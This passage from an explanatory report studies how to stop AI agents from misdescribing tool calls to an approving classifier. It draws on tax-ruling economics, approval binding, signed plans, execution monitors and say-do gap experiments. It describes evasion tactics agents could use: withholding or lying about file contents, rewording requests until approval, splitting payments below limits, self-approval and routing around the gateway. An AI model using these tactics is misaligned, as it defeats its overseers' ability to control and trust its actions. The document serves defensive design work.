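One of their three methods for training such classifiers adapts logistic regression, a standard technique that adds up weighted facts and accepts an applicant whose total is high enough. The adapted version allows no negative weights, so reporting a fact can never lower the total. Instead of deducting points for a fact that counts against an applicant, it awards points for the opposite fact. For example, a classifier built this way would award points for a statement that the file contains no e-mail addresses, and an agent that said nothing about them would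 not get those points.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested their methods on credit applications from four countries. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, and deleted 20% of the values at random to simulate information missing for innocent reasons. They then measured accuracy first with applicants who reported everything they had, and again with applicants who withheld information when doing so helped them. The table compares the adapted method with an ordinary logistic regression that fills each gap with the average or most common value. Both methods used all the available facts, with numbers sorted into categories.

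| Credit data | Ordinary, everything reported | Ordinary, facts withheld | Withholding-proof, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

When applicants disclosed everything, the classifier designed to handle withholding performed 0.4 to 3 percentage points worse than the ordinary one. But the ordinary classifier did little better than chance in two of the four countries when applicants withheld information.

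The trade-off was worse with only four facts per applicant. On the Polish data, the most consistent of the withholding-proof methods scored 65.9%. The ordinary classifier scored 71.4% when applicants disclosed everything and 66.0% when they withheld facts strategically, so the protection gave no benefit there. Withholding does less damage when the values used to fill the gaps happen to count against the applicant.

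Much of the harm falls on people whose information is missing for innocent reasons, just as immigrants without a credit history can struggle to get a credit card. If no one had an innocent reason for a missing score, the college could reject every applicant without one. The designer of a classifier for AI agents can often eliminate nearly all innocent gaps by using a form with required fields, because an agent can open the file and fill them in. A free-text description has no empty fields to reveal an omission, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

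### What it takes to deter a lie

If a required field makes an agent state whether the file contains e-mail addresses, the agent can't hide them by omission, but it can still lie by answering "no". Whether the lie benefits the agent depends on how likely someone is to discover it and what happens then. As the tax and customs cases show, the usual legal consequence is that the authority voids the ruling.

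The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers and a sender that cares about nothing but its average gain. Let a false description gain G if nobody detects it, and let p be the probability of detection. If detection voids the ruling and takes back the G, the sender ends up with nothing in those cases, and its average gain is

(1 − p) × G + p × 0 = G(1 − p).

This is above zero unless detection is certain, so voiding alone doesn't deter. Now add a penalty F on top of voiding. The average gain becomes G(1 − p) − pF, which is negative only if

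F > G(1 − p)/p.

With G = 100 and p = 0.2, lying gains 80 on average, so the penalty F has to exceed 400 to deter it. If p were 0.5, anything over 100 would be enough. The required penalty is larger when voiding comes too late to take anything back, as it does once the contractor has the customer file. The sender then keeps G even when someone detects the lie, so F has to exceed G/p, which is 500 when p = 0.2.

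US tax law adds a penalty of 75% of the unpaid tax when the underpayment is due to fraud. If G is the unpaid tax, a penalty of 0.75G is enough to deter fraud only when p, the chance of being caught, is above about 57%. The IRS audited roughly 1% of individual returns in 2007. A ruling makes a taxpayer more likely to be noticed than that, and extreme cases can bring criminal penalties, but the civil penalty alone would be a weak deterrent to a taxpayer who considered only the odds.

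The calculation so far assumes that an honest request would have gained the agent nothing. Often the agent could have got approval for a slightly different action, such as sending the file without the address column. If that action is worth H, lying benefits the agent only when it gains more than H on average, and the penalty must exceed (G(1 − p) − H)/p to deter it. With H = 60 in the same example, the threshold falls from 400 to 100, and with H = 80 no penalty is necessary. So a classifier that names the column to delete when it refuses a request may encourage honesty as much as a much heavier penalty would.

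An operator can also raise the probability of detection, p. Software can compare each tool call with the description that the classifier approved, and reliable matching sharply raises p for the facts it covers. Suppose an agent could gain 100 by misdescribing either the recipient or the contents of a file, with p = 0.2 for both. A program that compares e-mail addresses might raise p to 0.99 for the recipient. Lying about the recipient would then gain 1 on average instead of 80, and a penalty just above 1 would deter it. Lying about the contents would still gain 80 on average and require a penalty above 400 to deter, so an agent that follows its incentives would lie about the contents instead.

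Matching is still useful because one lie can't always replace another. Misdescribing the columns doesn't help an agent that needs to reach the subcontractor. The people who used to check recipients can also open files instead, which raises p for the contents. But an operator who judged the system by the number of mismatches between calls and descriptions could see that number fall almost to zero while misdescription continued in the parts the program doesn't check.

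### Why taxpayers rarely ask

All of this assumes that the agent asks. Tax scholars have long described advance rulings as indispensable, yet US taxpayers rarely use them. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, counted 5,782 letter rulings in 1981 and 1,436 in 2007. In 2007, taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS. The fee for a ruling had reached $10,000 by then, but rulings were already fairly uncommon when they were free, before 1987.

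Givati's explanation is mostly strategic. A taxpayer who files a return without asking for a ruling has about a 1% chance that the IRS will examine it, and asking for a ruling raises that chance to 100%. The IRS audits very large companies almost every year anyway, but an auditor may overlook a doubtful item that a ruling request would reveal.

The request also goes to the IRS's national office, whose staff know the law better than local auditors. This expertise is a disadvantage for taxpayers because they can appeal mistakes that go against them and keep quiet about mistakes in their favour, so they are better off with an examiner who makes more of both.

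A ruling protects the taxpayer from penalties, but Givati argues that this protection is worth little when the law is unclear, because the IRS can rarely penalise somebody for choosing a defensible reading. The taxpayers in his analysis are unsure about the law and aren't lying about the facts, so it explains who asks for a ruling better than it explains what they say. Still, it suggests that the operator of a classifier could easily make the mistake of using requests to decide which agents to watch more closely. The agents with the most doubtful plans would then have the most reason not to ask. Requiring approval for every tool call would remove that option, but would also give agents more reason to describe their actions selectively.

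Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues (2015), in *Boon or Bane*, also model the tax authority's side. They calculate the most an investor would pay for a ruling and the fee a revenue-maximising authority would charge. In their basic model, the fee is higher than any investor would pay, so no investor requests a ruling. Rulings become worthwhile for both sides if they save the authority enough on audits or if the extra documents applicants submit help it spot doubtful issues. Rulings may also raise revenue by encouraging investment that tax uncertainty would have prevented.

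Diller and colleagues assume that the investor is uncertain only about tax. *How Much to Pay for Tax Certainty* (Chen, Hieber and Sureth-Sloane, 2025) adds uncertain business returns. If much of the value of offering rulings comes from the documents, a classifier's operator who accepts a one-sentence description loses a good part of that value.

### Advice about the act and advice about the story

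In *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (Shavell, 1988), a person deciding whether to get legal advice before acting weighs its price against its expected value. Diller and colleagues summarise that value as the chance that the advice will change the decision multiplied by the benefit of the act. With a 5% chance and a benefit of $100,000, advice is worth $5,000, so a $10,000 ruling isn't worth buying. At the same 5% chance, an automated query that costs one cent is worth making whenever the act would bring in more than 20 cents.

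Whether cheap legal advice is an improvement depends on what people learn from it. *Legal Advice about Information to Present in Litigation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1989) separates advice that a person gets when considering an act from advice on which information to show a court afterwards. Advice before the act tends to improve people's conduct, while advice on what to show the court tends to get the client a better result, whether the court ends up with more information or less. People who expect help with what to show the court may also act differently in the first place. *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1990) argues that advice after an act lowers the sanctions people expect and so tends to encourage the acts that the sanctions are meant to prevent.

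When a classifier refuses an agent's query, the agent may learn not to send files with e-mail addresses, or it may learn only to leave the addresses out of its description. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, find that people buy more legal advice than is socially optimal when it tells them which errors the legal system is likely to make. An agent can similarly learn a classifier's errors by querying it repeatedly.

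### Agents that can ask all day

These economists wrote about people and firms, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference. The penalty F is the least certain part of that inference. A language model has no money to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the company that runs the agent. That company can't retrain a model it rents from a developer, but it could respond by switching to another model or developer, taking away tools, or having ordinary software list the columns in every request.

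On the other hand, a company is easier to deter than a taxpayer who asks once. If its agents submit 20 false descriptions and each has a 20% chance of being detected, the chance that all 20 go undetected is about 1%. A penalty that applies to the whole company, such as losing fast approvals for all its agents, is therefore a serious threat even though each lie would probably succeed.

A fine on the owner doesn't make a model more honest if the model knows nothing about it. The penalty could affect the model through its instructions or through training. In training, the same calculation applies with reward in place of money. If the developer penalises only the false descriptions it detects, and the penalty is below G(1 − p)/p, lying earns more reward on average than making no request, and training will tend to reinforce it. Above that level, training discourages lying overall but may still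 favour the kinds of lie that the developer doesn't detect.

Developers have an advantage over a tax office because they can create the practice files themselves, so they know what is in each one and can bring p close to 1. A model trained this way could still behave differently if it could tell that nobody was checking. Penalties are also of limited use against careless summaries, because an agent that never noticed the e-mail addresses wasn't choosing whether to lie about them. They may still push a company to make its agents look more carefully.

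An agent can easily reword a request and submit it again, which creates a problem that tax offices have mostly avoided. Suppose a classifier wrongly approves a bad request 5% of the time, independently for each wording. An agent that tries 20 wordings then has a 64% chance of getting at least one approval. Real errors are less independent, since a classifier that rejects one wording will probably reject similar ones, but the agent can also learn from each refusal. Like Givati's taxpayer, it can keep the mistakes in its favour and contest the others. Even the IRS lets applicants withdraw when a refusal is coming, and they withdrew about 320 of some 1,650 requests a year between 2002 and 2006. Krishnaswamy and colleagues likewise warn that applicants who don't know how a classifier works may learn to exploit it if it makes similar decisions repeatedly.

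Charging for every query would discourage agents from leaving out facts and asking again after a refusal, but it would also discourage honest agents from asking. An operator could instead charge only for repeat requests about the same action after a refusal. It could also require the new request to include every fact from the old one. An agent could then add a fact or change its plan, but couldn't leave out e-mail addresses it had already mentioned. A truthful classifier, as Krishnaswamy and colleagues define it, already removes the gain from dropping facts, but not the gain from describing the same facts in more flattering words.

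The operator could counter rewording by generating several paraphrases of each request and acting on the classifier's strictest answer. However, this would also block more requests from honest agents. If the classifier wrongly refuses 5% of good requests and its errors are independent, using the strictest of five answers would raise that rate to about 23%.

Quick and easy exchanges also help the classifier, because it can ask questions. A tax office that wants more information has to write to the applicant and wait, but a classifier can ask within a second whether any column contains e-mail addresses. An agent that saw the addresses and left them out of its description then has to disclose them or lie. If it lies, the operator has a specific false statement to check against the file.

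## Ways to tie the executed action to its description

Binding is a technical guarantee that only the action a classifier ruled on can execute under that ruling. If a program reliably compares each call's recipient with the approved one, an agent gains almost nothing by lying about the recipient. This works only if the approval identifies one particular call and the agent cannot forge the approval, use it twice, or change the call after the comparison.

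*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a design called Agent Step-Up, which requires that a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and that the approval commits to exactly the action that executes. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition, because anyone who can write in the chat can supply it. Permission to "use the e-mail tool this session" fails the second. European payment rules already tie a payment code to the amount and the payee in a similar way, and Kodathala and colleagues don't claim that any of their cryptography is new. The approver in Agent Step-Up is a person with a phone, but a classifier that signs its decisions could fill that role.

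### Binding one call

Suppose the agent has deleted the column of names from the customer file and is about to e-mail the file to the contractor. It submits the call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine. The gateway has the password for the mail server and the agent doesn't, so the agent can't send the e-mail on its own.

The gateway first puts the call into a canonical form, meaning a single fixed way of writing it. Two texts can express the same call with the arguments in a different order, extra spaces, or capital letters in an address, and a program that compared the texts would treat them as different calls. The Agent Step-Up gateway converts addresses to lower case, turns file names into full paths, and splits shell commands into lists of separate arguments. It rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. It also adds the context, including the user, the agent,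 the session and an expiry time. Simplified, the result for the customer file might look like this:

```
{"agent":"agent-12",
 "args":{"attachment":"/work/exports/customers.csv",
         "subject":"Sales data",
         "to":"ana@contractor.example"},
 "expires":"2026-12-07T17:00Z",
 "session":"s-481","tool":"send_email","user":"u-07"}
```

The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published specification, fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the format of numbers. A comparable approval design from Microsoft departs from it by writing decimal numbers the way Python does, and Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another language. The checker would then refuse a valid approval rather than accept a false one, which is safe but would still block legitimate work.

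Next, the gateway computes the digest. If Δ is the canonical call, the digest is

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)),

where SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits. Changing one letter of the address gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

The approver then signs. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature covers

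c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, approval number, nonce, g})),

where the tag is a fixed label, the nonce is a random number that the gateway uses only once, and g is empty unless the approver also allows similar calls in future. The named fields prevent a subtle ambiguity. If the gateway simply joined the values together, approval number 12 followed by nonce 3 would give the same text as approval number 1 followed by nonce 23, and one signature could serve for both.

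Finally, the agent presents the approval number. The gateway marks the approval as used in a single indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the same approval, and then executes the call it stored at the beginning. The agent doesn't have to resend the arguments, but if it does resend them, the gateway computes their digest and compares it with the approved one.

Suppose the contractor writes that a subcontractor will do the analysis, and the agent presents its approval with the subcontractor's address in the call. One field of the canonical form has changed, so the digests don't match, and the gateway returns an "effect mismatch" error without sending anything. If the agent presents only the approval number, the file goes to the contractor, as approved. To send the file to the subcontractor, the agent must request approval again with the new address, and the classifier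 can then check whether the subcontractor has signed a confidentiality agreement. The agent that treats its approval as standing permission also fails, because by the second morning it has already used the approval.

Kodathala and colleagues ran scripted attacks of this sort with a simulated approver. The agent changed the arguments after approval, reused an old approval, extended a standing permission to a new recipient, or swapped the file behind a link. All four attacks succeeded every time against an approval that covered a whole session, and none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. They point out that this result is expected from the construction. It may be more useful to know that Agent Step-Up adds little delay. The gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to prepare a call for approval and 3.4 to check the signature, not counting network time or the approver's time.

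When the gateway can't execute the call itself, for instance because another company runs the mail server, it can issue a signed token containing the digest, the server's name, an expiry time and a single-use number. The mail server checks all four before acting.

### What the proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin to look for attacks they hadn't thought of. Tamarin is a program that proves statements about security protocols for any number of sessions or finds a counterexample. In the model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every call, writes every explanation, reads everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message.

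Tamarin proved that a call executes under an approval only if the approver had earlier approved exactly that call, and that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved that anyone with the public key can verify which digest the approver's device signed. An agent's owner could use the signed receipt in a later dispute, as the IRS used its own file against the charity that claimed to have sent a brochure.

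The first of these results depends on three assumptions, and Tamarin found an attack whenever Kodathala and colleagues dropped one of them:

- The approver decides from the call itself and not from the agent's explanation. Otherwise, the agent can write "send 5 to alice" beside a payment of 500 to an attacker. The signature is then perfectly valid, and it covers the payment of 500.
- Only the rightful owner can register the first signing key. Otherwise, the agent registers a key of its own and approves its own calls.
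- The page that shows the call passes the same call to the signing device. Phones sign such requests without displaying them, so a dishonest page could show one call and obtain a signature for another.

A classifier that signs its own rulings could meet the second and third assumptions if its keys and servers are properly secured. The first is harder to meet, because a classifier that rules on a sentence such as "send the contractor a customer file with names removed" is relying on the agent's explanation. Binding the call to that ruling would guarantee that the e-mail is sent exactly as submitted, even if it doesn't match the sentence. Agent Step-Up therefore builds the approver's screen from the canonical call and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. When Kodathala and colleagues tested language models as approvers, the models caught far more attacks when shown that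 screen than when shown the agent's account.

The proof covers a model of the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it. It also doesn't cover free text that a standing permission leaves open.

### Drafts for a common interface

Two individual Internet-Drafts by one inventor propose rules for any software that runs tool calls. Anyone may submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The drafts are not standards, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it. They are useful mainly for cases that don't arise with a simple e-mail.

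*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) proposes tying each approval to the version of the policy in force when the classifier gave it. If the operator changed the policy or revoked permissions, earlier unused approvals would stop working, so the revocation would take effect before the transaction. The approval would also record how many agents had handed the task on, so that an approval for one agent wouldn't automatically work for another further down the chain.

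The companion draft, *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026), deals with agents that make several calls at once or work through a web browser. Each call in a batch would need its own approval. If the connection failed after a call had run, the software would fetch the original result rather than run the call again. A click in a browser has no arguments to put in canonical form, so the digest would have to cover the values actually in the web form at the time of the click. If the software couldn't read those values, it would have to refuse the click or refer it to someone, rather than rely on the agent's description of the form.

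### Plans with gaps in them

If each call is bound to its description separately, an agent can still send a sales file with numbers in place of names under one approval and the list matching numbers to names under another. A classifier would need the whole plan to detect that the two files go together. A signed action plan extends the binding to all the calls. It is a machine-readable list of intended tool calls, signed so that later changes can be detected.

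If the agent knows every argument in advance, a digest of a list of calls works just like a digest of one call, but usually the agent doesn't. For example, when it plans to look up the contractor's address and then write to it, the address is not yet known. The plan can still specify where the address will come from.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a simple interpreter executes it without adding, removing or reordering steps. The plan can only fetch a saved result, call a tool, have an isolated model extract something from a text, show something to the user, branch, or loop. It can't do arithmetic or join pieces of text, so a checker can determine which earlier results each step uses. The planning model never sees what the tools return, so a malicious instruction in an e-mail can't make it change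 the plan.

SPA also never asks the planner to repair a rejected plan, so the planner can't keep rewording it until the checker lets it through.

The checker deals with unknown values by labelling them. Each value has a confidentiality level C, for how secret it is, and an integrity level I, for how far the system can trust it. A value computed from several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. A tool t may receive a value v only if

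C(v) ≤ C_max(t) and I(v) ≥ I_min(t),

where the operator sets the limits for each tool. (This is the simple case in which all levels lie on one scale.) A step inside a branch also takes on the labels of whatever decided the branch, so untrusted data can't trigger a payment merely by choosing between two steps of the plan.

In the customer file example, the labels would work well for checking the recipient. An address from the company's contact list could be labeled trusted, and one copied from an incoming e-mail untrusted. If the mail tool required a trusted recipient, SPA would reject the plan to use the subcontractor's address before anything ran, and it wouldn't need the actual address to do so. The plan would still be rejected if the agent saved the address and used it the next day, because saved values keep their labels.

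The labels handle the contents less well. Processing a value never lowers its confidentiality in SPA, so the file keeps the same confidentiality label after the agent deletes the names. The operator can allow or forbid the mail tool to receive confidential customer data, but can't allow it only when the names have been removed.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. They ran each version of the system 949 times under attack. They also built a version of the benchmark in which each task spans several requests. The planner was a small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

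| Test | Labels | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Fixing the plan in advance prevented most of the attacks, since almost none succeeded even with the labels off. Turning the labels on reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. In the single-request test, SPA rejected about 53% of plans for breaking a label rule, typically because the plan passed a tool's output to a tool that accepted only trusted values. The benchmark counted two attacks in the last row even though SPA had refused the plan in both runs.

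These results may understate how well the labels work. The labels are meant to stop an attacker from supplying a value, such as an account number, that a correct plan then uses. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack in their test relied mostly on injected instructions and only weakly tried delayed attacks, in which a stored value does harm later.

### A verified plan and an agent that wanders off it

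SPA's interpreter can't depart from the plan, but it can't adapt either. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) keeps a language model in charge of each step and adds an execution monitor, a program outside the agent that checks each tool call and stops those that break a rule or depart from the plan.

People first turn the organisation's written policy into logical formulas, with a language model producing a first version. One airline rule says that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. As a formula, it reads

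∀c ∃c′: c′ ≺ c, c′.reservation = c.reservation, c′.result = true,

where c is a cancellation, c′ is a check that no flight has been flown, and ≺ means "comes before".

For each task, the model writes a plan as a set of states with conditions for moving between them. Dafny, a program verifier, then checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the formulas. In He and colleagues' example, a plan looks up the reservation, checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels. Dafny finds a path that reaches the cancellation without checking for flown flights. Soteria reports which rule failed, and the model repairs the plan before any tool runs. If the plan still fails after eight retries, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified version and relies on the monitor.

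For the customer file, a similar rule could allow an agent to send a file only after a tool had inspected that same file and reported no identifying columns. The rule would have caught the e-mail addresses because it depends on the inspection result rather than what the agent wrote in its request.

In Soteria's normal mode, the monitor enforces the rules but not the plan. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. The lookup isn't in the plan, but it breaks no rule, so the monitor allows it. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls the plan allows at that point, which would block the lookup. If a classifier had approved the plan, only strict mode would hold the agent to it.

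He and colleagues tested the normal mode on 207 tasks with four models. They counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule. For two of the models, they also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: successes | Rules broken | Gemini 3 Flash: successes | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
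| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan built from ready-made parts | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| The same with the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan made little difference when the agent could still depart from it. Adding the monitor removed all the remaining violations. It also raised the success rate, because a blocked agent could consult the plan for another way to proceed.

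Across all 207 tasks, no model broke a rule under Soteria. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded on 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best competing system. It cost about 80 cents per airline task, compared with 32 cents for the unguarded agent. On a set of long computer tasks, the unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. Soteria completed 18.6%, all without breaking a rule.

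The perfect score may overstate how well agents followed the rules, because He and colleagues measured violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforced. They also corrected and added formulas while auditing the results. An agent could break a rule that nobody had written down without affecting the score.

Writing the rules down correctly is hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark on which language models correctly translated ordinary language into a formal planning language only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. For each of the three benchmarks, He and colleagues had people check every formula, which took a few hours.

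Dantas and colleagues also describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria did far better, perhaps because its agents had a verified route to return to. The results are only roughly comparable, though, because the earlier figure comes from a single study with different tasks.

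### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor of this kind, however well someone writes them. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and can only halt it when it is about to break a rule. Write σ for a complete run of the program, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and P(σ) for the statement that the run is acceptable. Such a monitor judges each run on its own and can't see the future, so it can enforce a rule only if two things hold:

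- If P(τ) is false for some finite beginning τ, then P is false for every run that begins with τ.
- If P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is already false for some i.

Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if any violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can repair it. "Execute only calls in the approved plan" is a safety property because the first unapproved call breaks it permanently.

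"Delete the exported file after sending it" is not a safety property. However long the agent waits, it could still delete the file at the next step, so the monitor never has a reason to halt it. Halting the agent would also ensure that it never deleted the file.

A rule that the contractor must learn nothing about who the customers are fails for another reason, which is that a monitor sees only the actual run. To tell whether the file reveals who the customers are, it would have to compare that run with others in which the customers were different people. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as "no customer file leaves the company", but then it also blocks files that would have revealed nothing. SPA's labels involve much the same tradeoff.

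A monitor can't enforce even some safety properties. For example, it can't enforce a deadline by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Basin et al. (2012) account for this in the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An AI agent's monitor would only be able to observe the contractor's decision to forward the file.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes edit automata, monitors that can also suppress a step or insert one of their own. In its example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. When a customer takes apples, the monitor holds the action back. If payment follows, the monitor releases both actions together, and if the customer does something else, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. A gateway could treat an e-mail and its entry in the disclosure log the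 same way, releasing the e-mail only once the entry exists.

In theory, the gain is smaller than the example suggests. Bauer and colleagues proved that if the program might take any steps in any order, an edit automaton that leaves every acceptable run unchanged can still enforce only safety properties. It can enforce more when something restricts the possible runs. For example, if every run ends with an explicit stop signal, the monitor can wait for the signal and then insert whatever is missing. Agents fit this condition fairly well, since the software around the model can detect when the agent declares a task finished. The gateway could then delete the exported file if the agent hadn't. Soteria likewise checks for unfinished duties at the end of a task, such as reading a file back after writing it.

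A monitor can insert only steps it can perform. Bauer and colleagues note that it can't sign a document with someone else's private key. It couldn't supply a customer's missing consent either.

### Programs that carry a description of themselves

A monitor works with less information than a checker that can examine the whole program in advance. Schneider discusses proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a given rule, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. This method is awkward when the program's author doesn't know which rules the user will want.

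In 2003, R. Sekar and co-authors proposed an alternative called model-carrying code, probably the closest precedent in computer security for an advance ruling. The program comes with a model of its behaviour, a compact description of which requests it may make to the operating system and in what order. Before the program runs, the user's computer compares the model with the user's policy. If they conflict, the user can reject the program or relax the policy. While the program runs, a monitor compares its requests with the model and intervenes if they differ.

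The scheme doesn't depend on the author's honesty. Let B be the set of things the program actually gets to do, M the set that its model allows, and P the set that the policy allows. The check before the run establishes that M ⊆ P, and the monitor ensures that B ⊆ M. Together they give

B ⊆ M ⊆ P,

so the program stays within the policy even if its author lied about it. An author who leaves "sends e-mail" out of the model gets a program that can't send e-mail.

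An AI agent could submit a similar model with its request, stating that it may read one named file, send one e-mail to the contractor with that file attached, and do nothing else. The agent would gain nothing by leaving an action out, because the monitor would block any action the model didn't include. This gives the agent a reason to describe its plan fully, but only for facts the monitor can observe. The monitor can't observe the names of the file's columns, for example, unless it opens the file.

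### What binding leaves open

A digest proves that two things are the same, but it can't verify a statement about them. In the case of the undisclosed e-mail addresses, every digest matches. In the notation used earlier, binding fixes the action a, but the ruling R(d) can still differ from C(s, a) because the description d left out part of the state s.

Better inputs help more than stronger cryptography. The gateway could read the column headings itself and add them to the request, so that the classifier's decision would rest on facts the agent hadn't written. The operator could also include the agent's description in the signed data, which would settle later disputes about what the agent had said but wouldn't make the description true.

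The canonical call in the example contains only the file's path, so it stays the same when a colleague adds dates of birth to the file. A digest of the file's contents would catch that, but it would also reject the file if someone corrected one misspelt street, and a file sent every morning would need a new ruling each time. A digest of the column headings alone would be a reasonable compromise. It would allow new sales and reject a new column, but it would miss a customer's name typed into a comments column.

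Other facts, such as whether the contractor has signed a confidentiality agreement or a customer has consented, aren't in the call or the file. The agent's word isn't enough to establish them, so the gateway needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a signed record it can look up. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' attack scenarios, the agent claimed that a user had asked it to save something to memory. The policy allowed such requests without approval, and the attack succeeded every time, against Agent Step-Up as well as the weaker designs. When no record exists, the classifier can fall back on a conditional ruling like the IRS's.

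All of this applies only to actions that pass through the gateway. Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. An agent that couldn't e-mail the customer file might copy it to a shared folder, upload it with a shell command, or ask another agent to send it. Das would require every path to the same effect to be either checked or blocked. In practice, that means keeping passwords and network access away from the agent. Kodathala and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the agent escapes from its sandbox. Yang and colleagues also found software altering commands between the gateway and the final program. Passing a list of separate arguments instead of one long string, as Agent Step-Up does, avoids some of those errors.

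An agent can also follow the rules on each call but break them over a series of calls. In the scripted attacks, an agent that split a large payment into small ones, each below the amount that needed approval, succeeded every time. It never succeeded when the gateway also tracked the total and required fresh approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. Payments are easy to add up, but it is much harder to write a check that detects when a sales file and a list of customer numbers would be revealing in combination.

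Exact matching treats harmless and harmful changes alike. If the agent changes the subject line from "Sales data" to "Sales data, November", the digest changes as completely as if it had changed the recipient. Agent Step-Up lets an approver allow a limited number of similar calls for a limited time. The amount may then vary up to a cap, and free text may vary up to a certain length, while recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed. But if the body of the e-mail is free text, the agent could paste the customers' names into it.

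The alternative is to match by meaning and have a model decide whether the new call is still what the classifier approved. The model would have to judge whether a subcontractor counts as "a contractor", which is the kind of question the ruling was supposed to settle, and an agent could learn which mistakes the model makes, as it could with the classifier. It seems safer to match exactly on the recipient, the file and its columns, allow some freedom in the subject line, and send every other change back for a new ruling. That may add only a few seconds when the classifier is automated, but it gives a human approver another prompt to read, and the approver may already have stopped reading them.

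## Experiments on whether models do what they say

Binding a call to its approval is most useful if agents often depart from what they announce. Experimenters measure this with the say-do gap, the share of cases in which an agent says it will do one thing but does another. Results from 2026 range from under 1% of decisions in a poker game to nearly half of replies to requests for reminders and similar favours. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the experimenters counted as a statement and how they interpreted it.

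### A decision line at the poker table

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each play 200 hands of Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players repeatedly choose to fold, check, call or raise. Four copies of the same model played at each table, under different instructions. One copy had to reason step by step, write its choice on a line beginning "DECISION:", and then give the action in the machine-readable form that the game executed. The decision line is a very short description of the action, and the machine-readable form works like a tool call.

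Wang separates two possible failures, one where the model's conclusion doesn't follow from its reasoning and one where its action doesn't follow from its conclusion. The second was rare, with the action contradicting the decision line in 0.7% of Haiku's decisions, 1.4% of DeepSeek's and 1.8% of Gemini's. DeepSeek's figure covers only the 62% of its replies that contained the line, because the others ended before reaching it.

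Conclusions were less reliable. In further games of 150 hands for Haiku and 200 for DeepSeek, the models also had to write down their equity (roughly, the chance of winning the pot), the pot odds (the price of staying in, as a share of the pot after paying it), and this rule:

fold if equity < pot odds; raise if equity > pot odds + 0.05; otherwise call.

In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. It restated the rule, which required a raise because 0.42 is more than 0.217, but then decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Mistakes of this kind made up a third of the 653 Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8.4% of DeepSeek's. The other errors came from poor estimates of equity or were close decisions. In all but one of its 218 mistakes of this kind, Haiku acted more cautiously than the rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically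 cut these mistakes from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

An agent handling the customer file could make the same kind of mistake. It could open the file, note the column of e-mail addresses, still conclude that the file identified nobody, and then send exactly the file it had said it would send.

### How a parser can invent a gap

Wang also compared the models' conclusions with their actions without using the decision line. A simple parser searched each model's free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the conclusion. By this method, the action contradicted the conclusion 26.4% of the time for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini.

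Most of those contradictions were parser errors. A player that writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the parser often picked the wrong one. It also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's replies and a quarter of Gemini's. DeepSeek returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so the parser had almost nothing to read.

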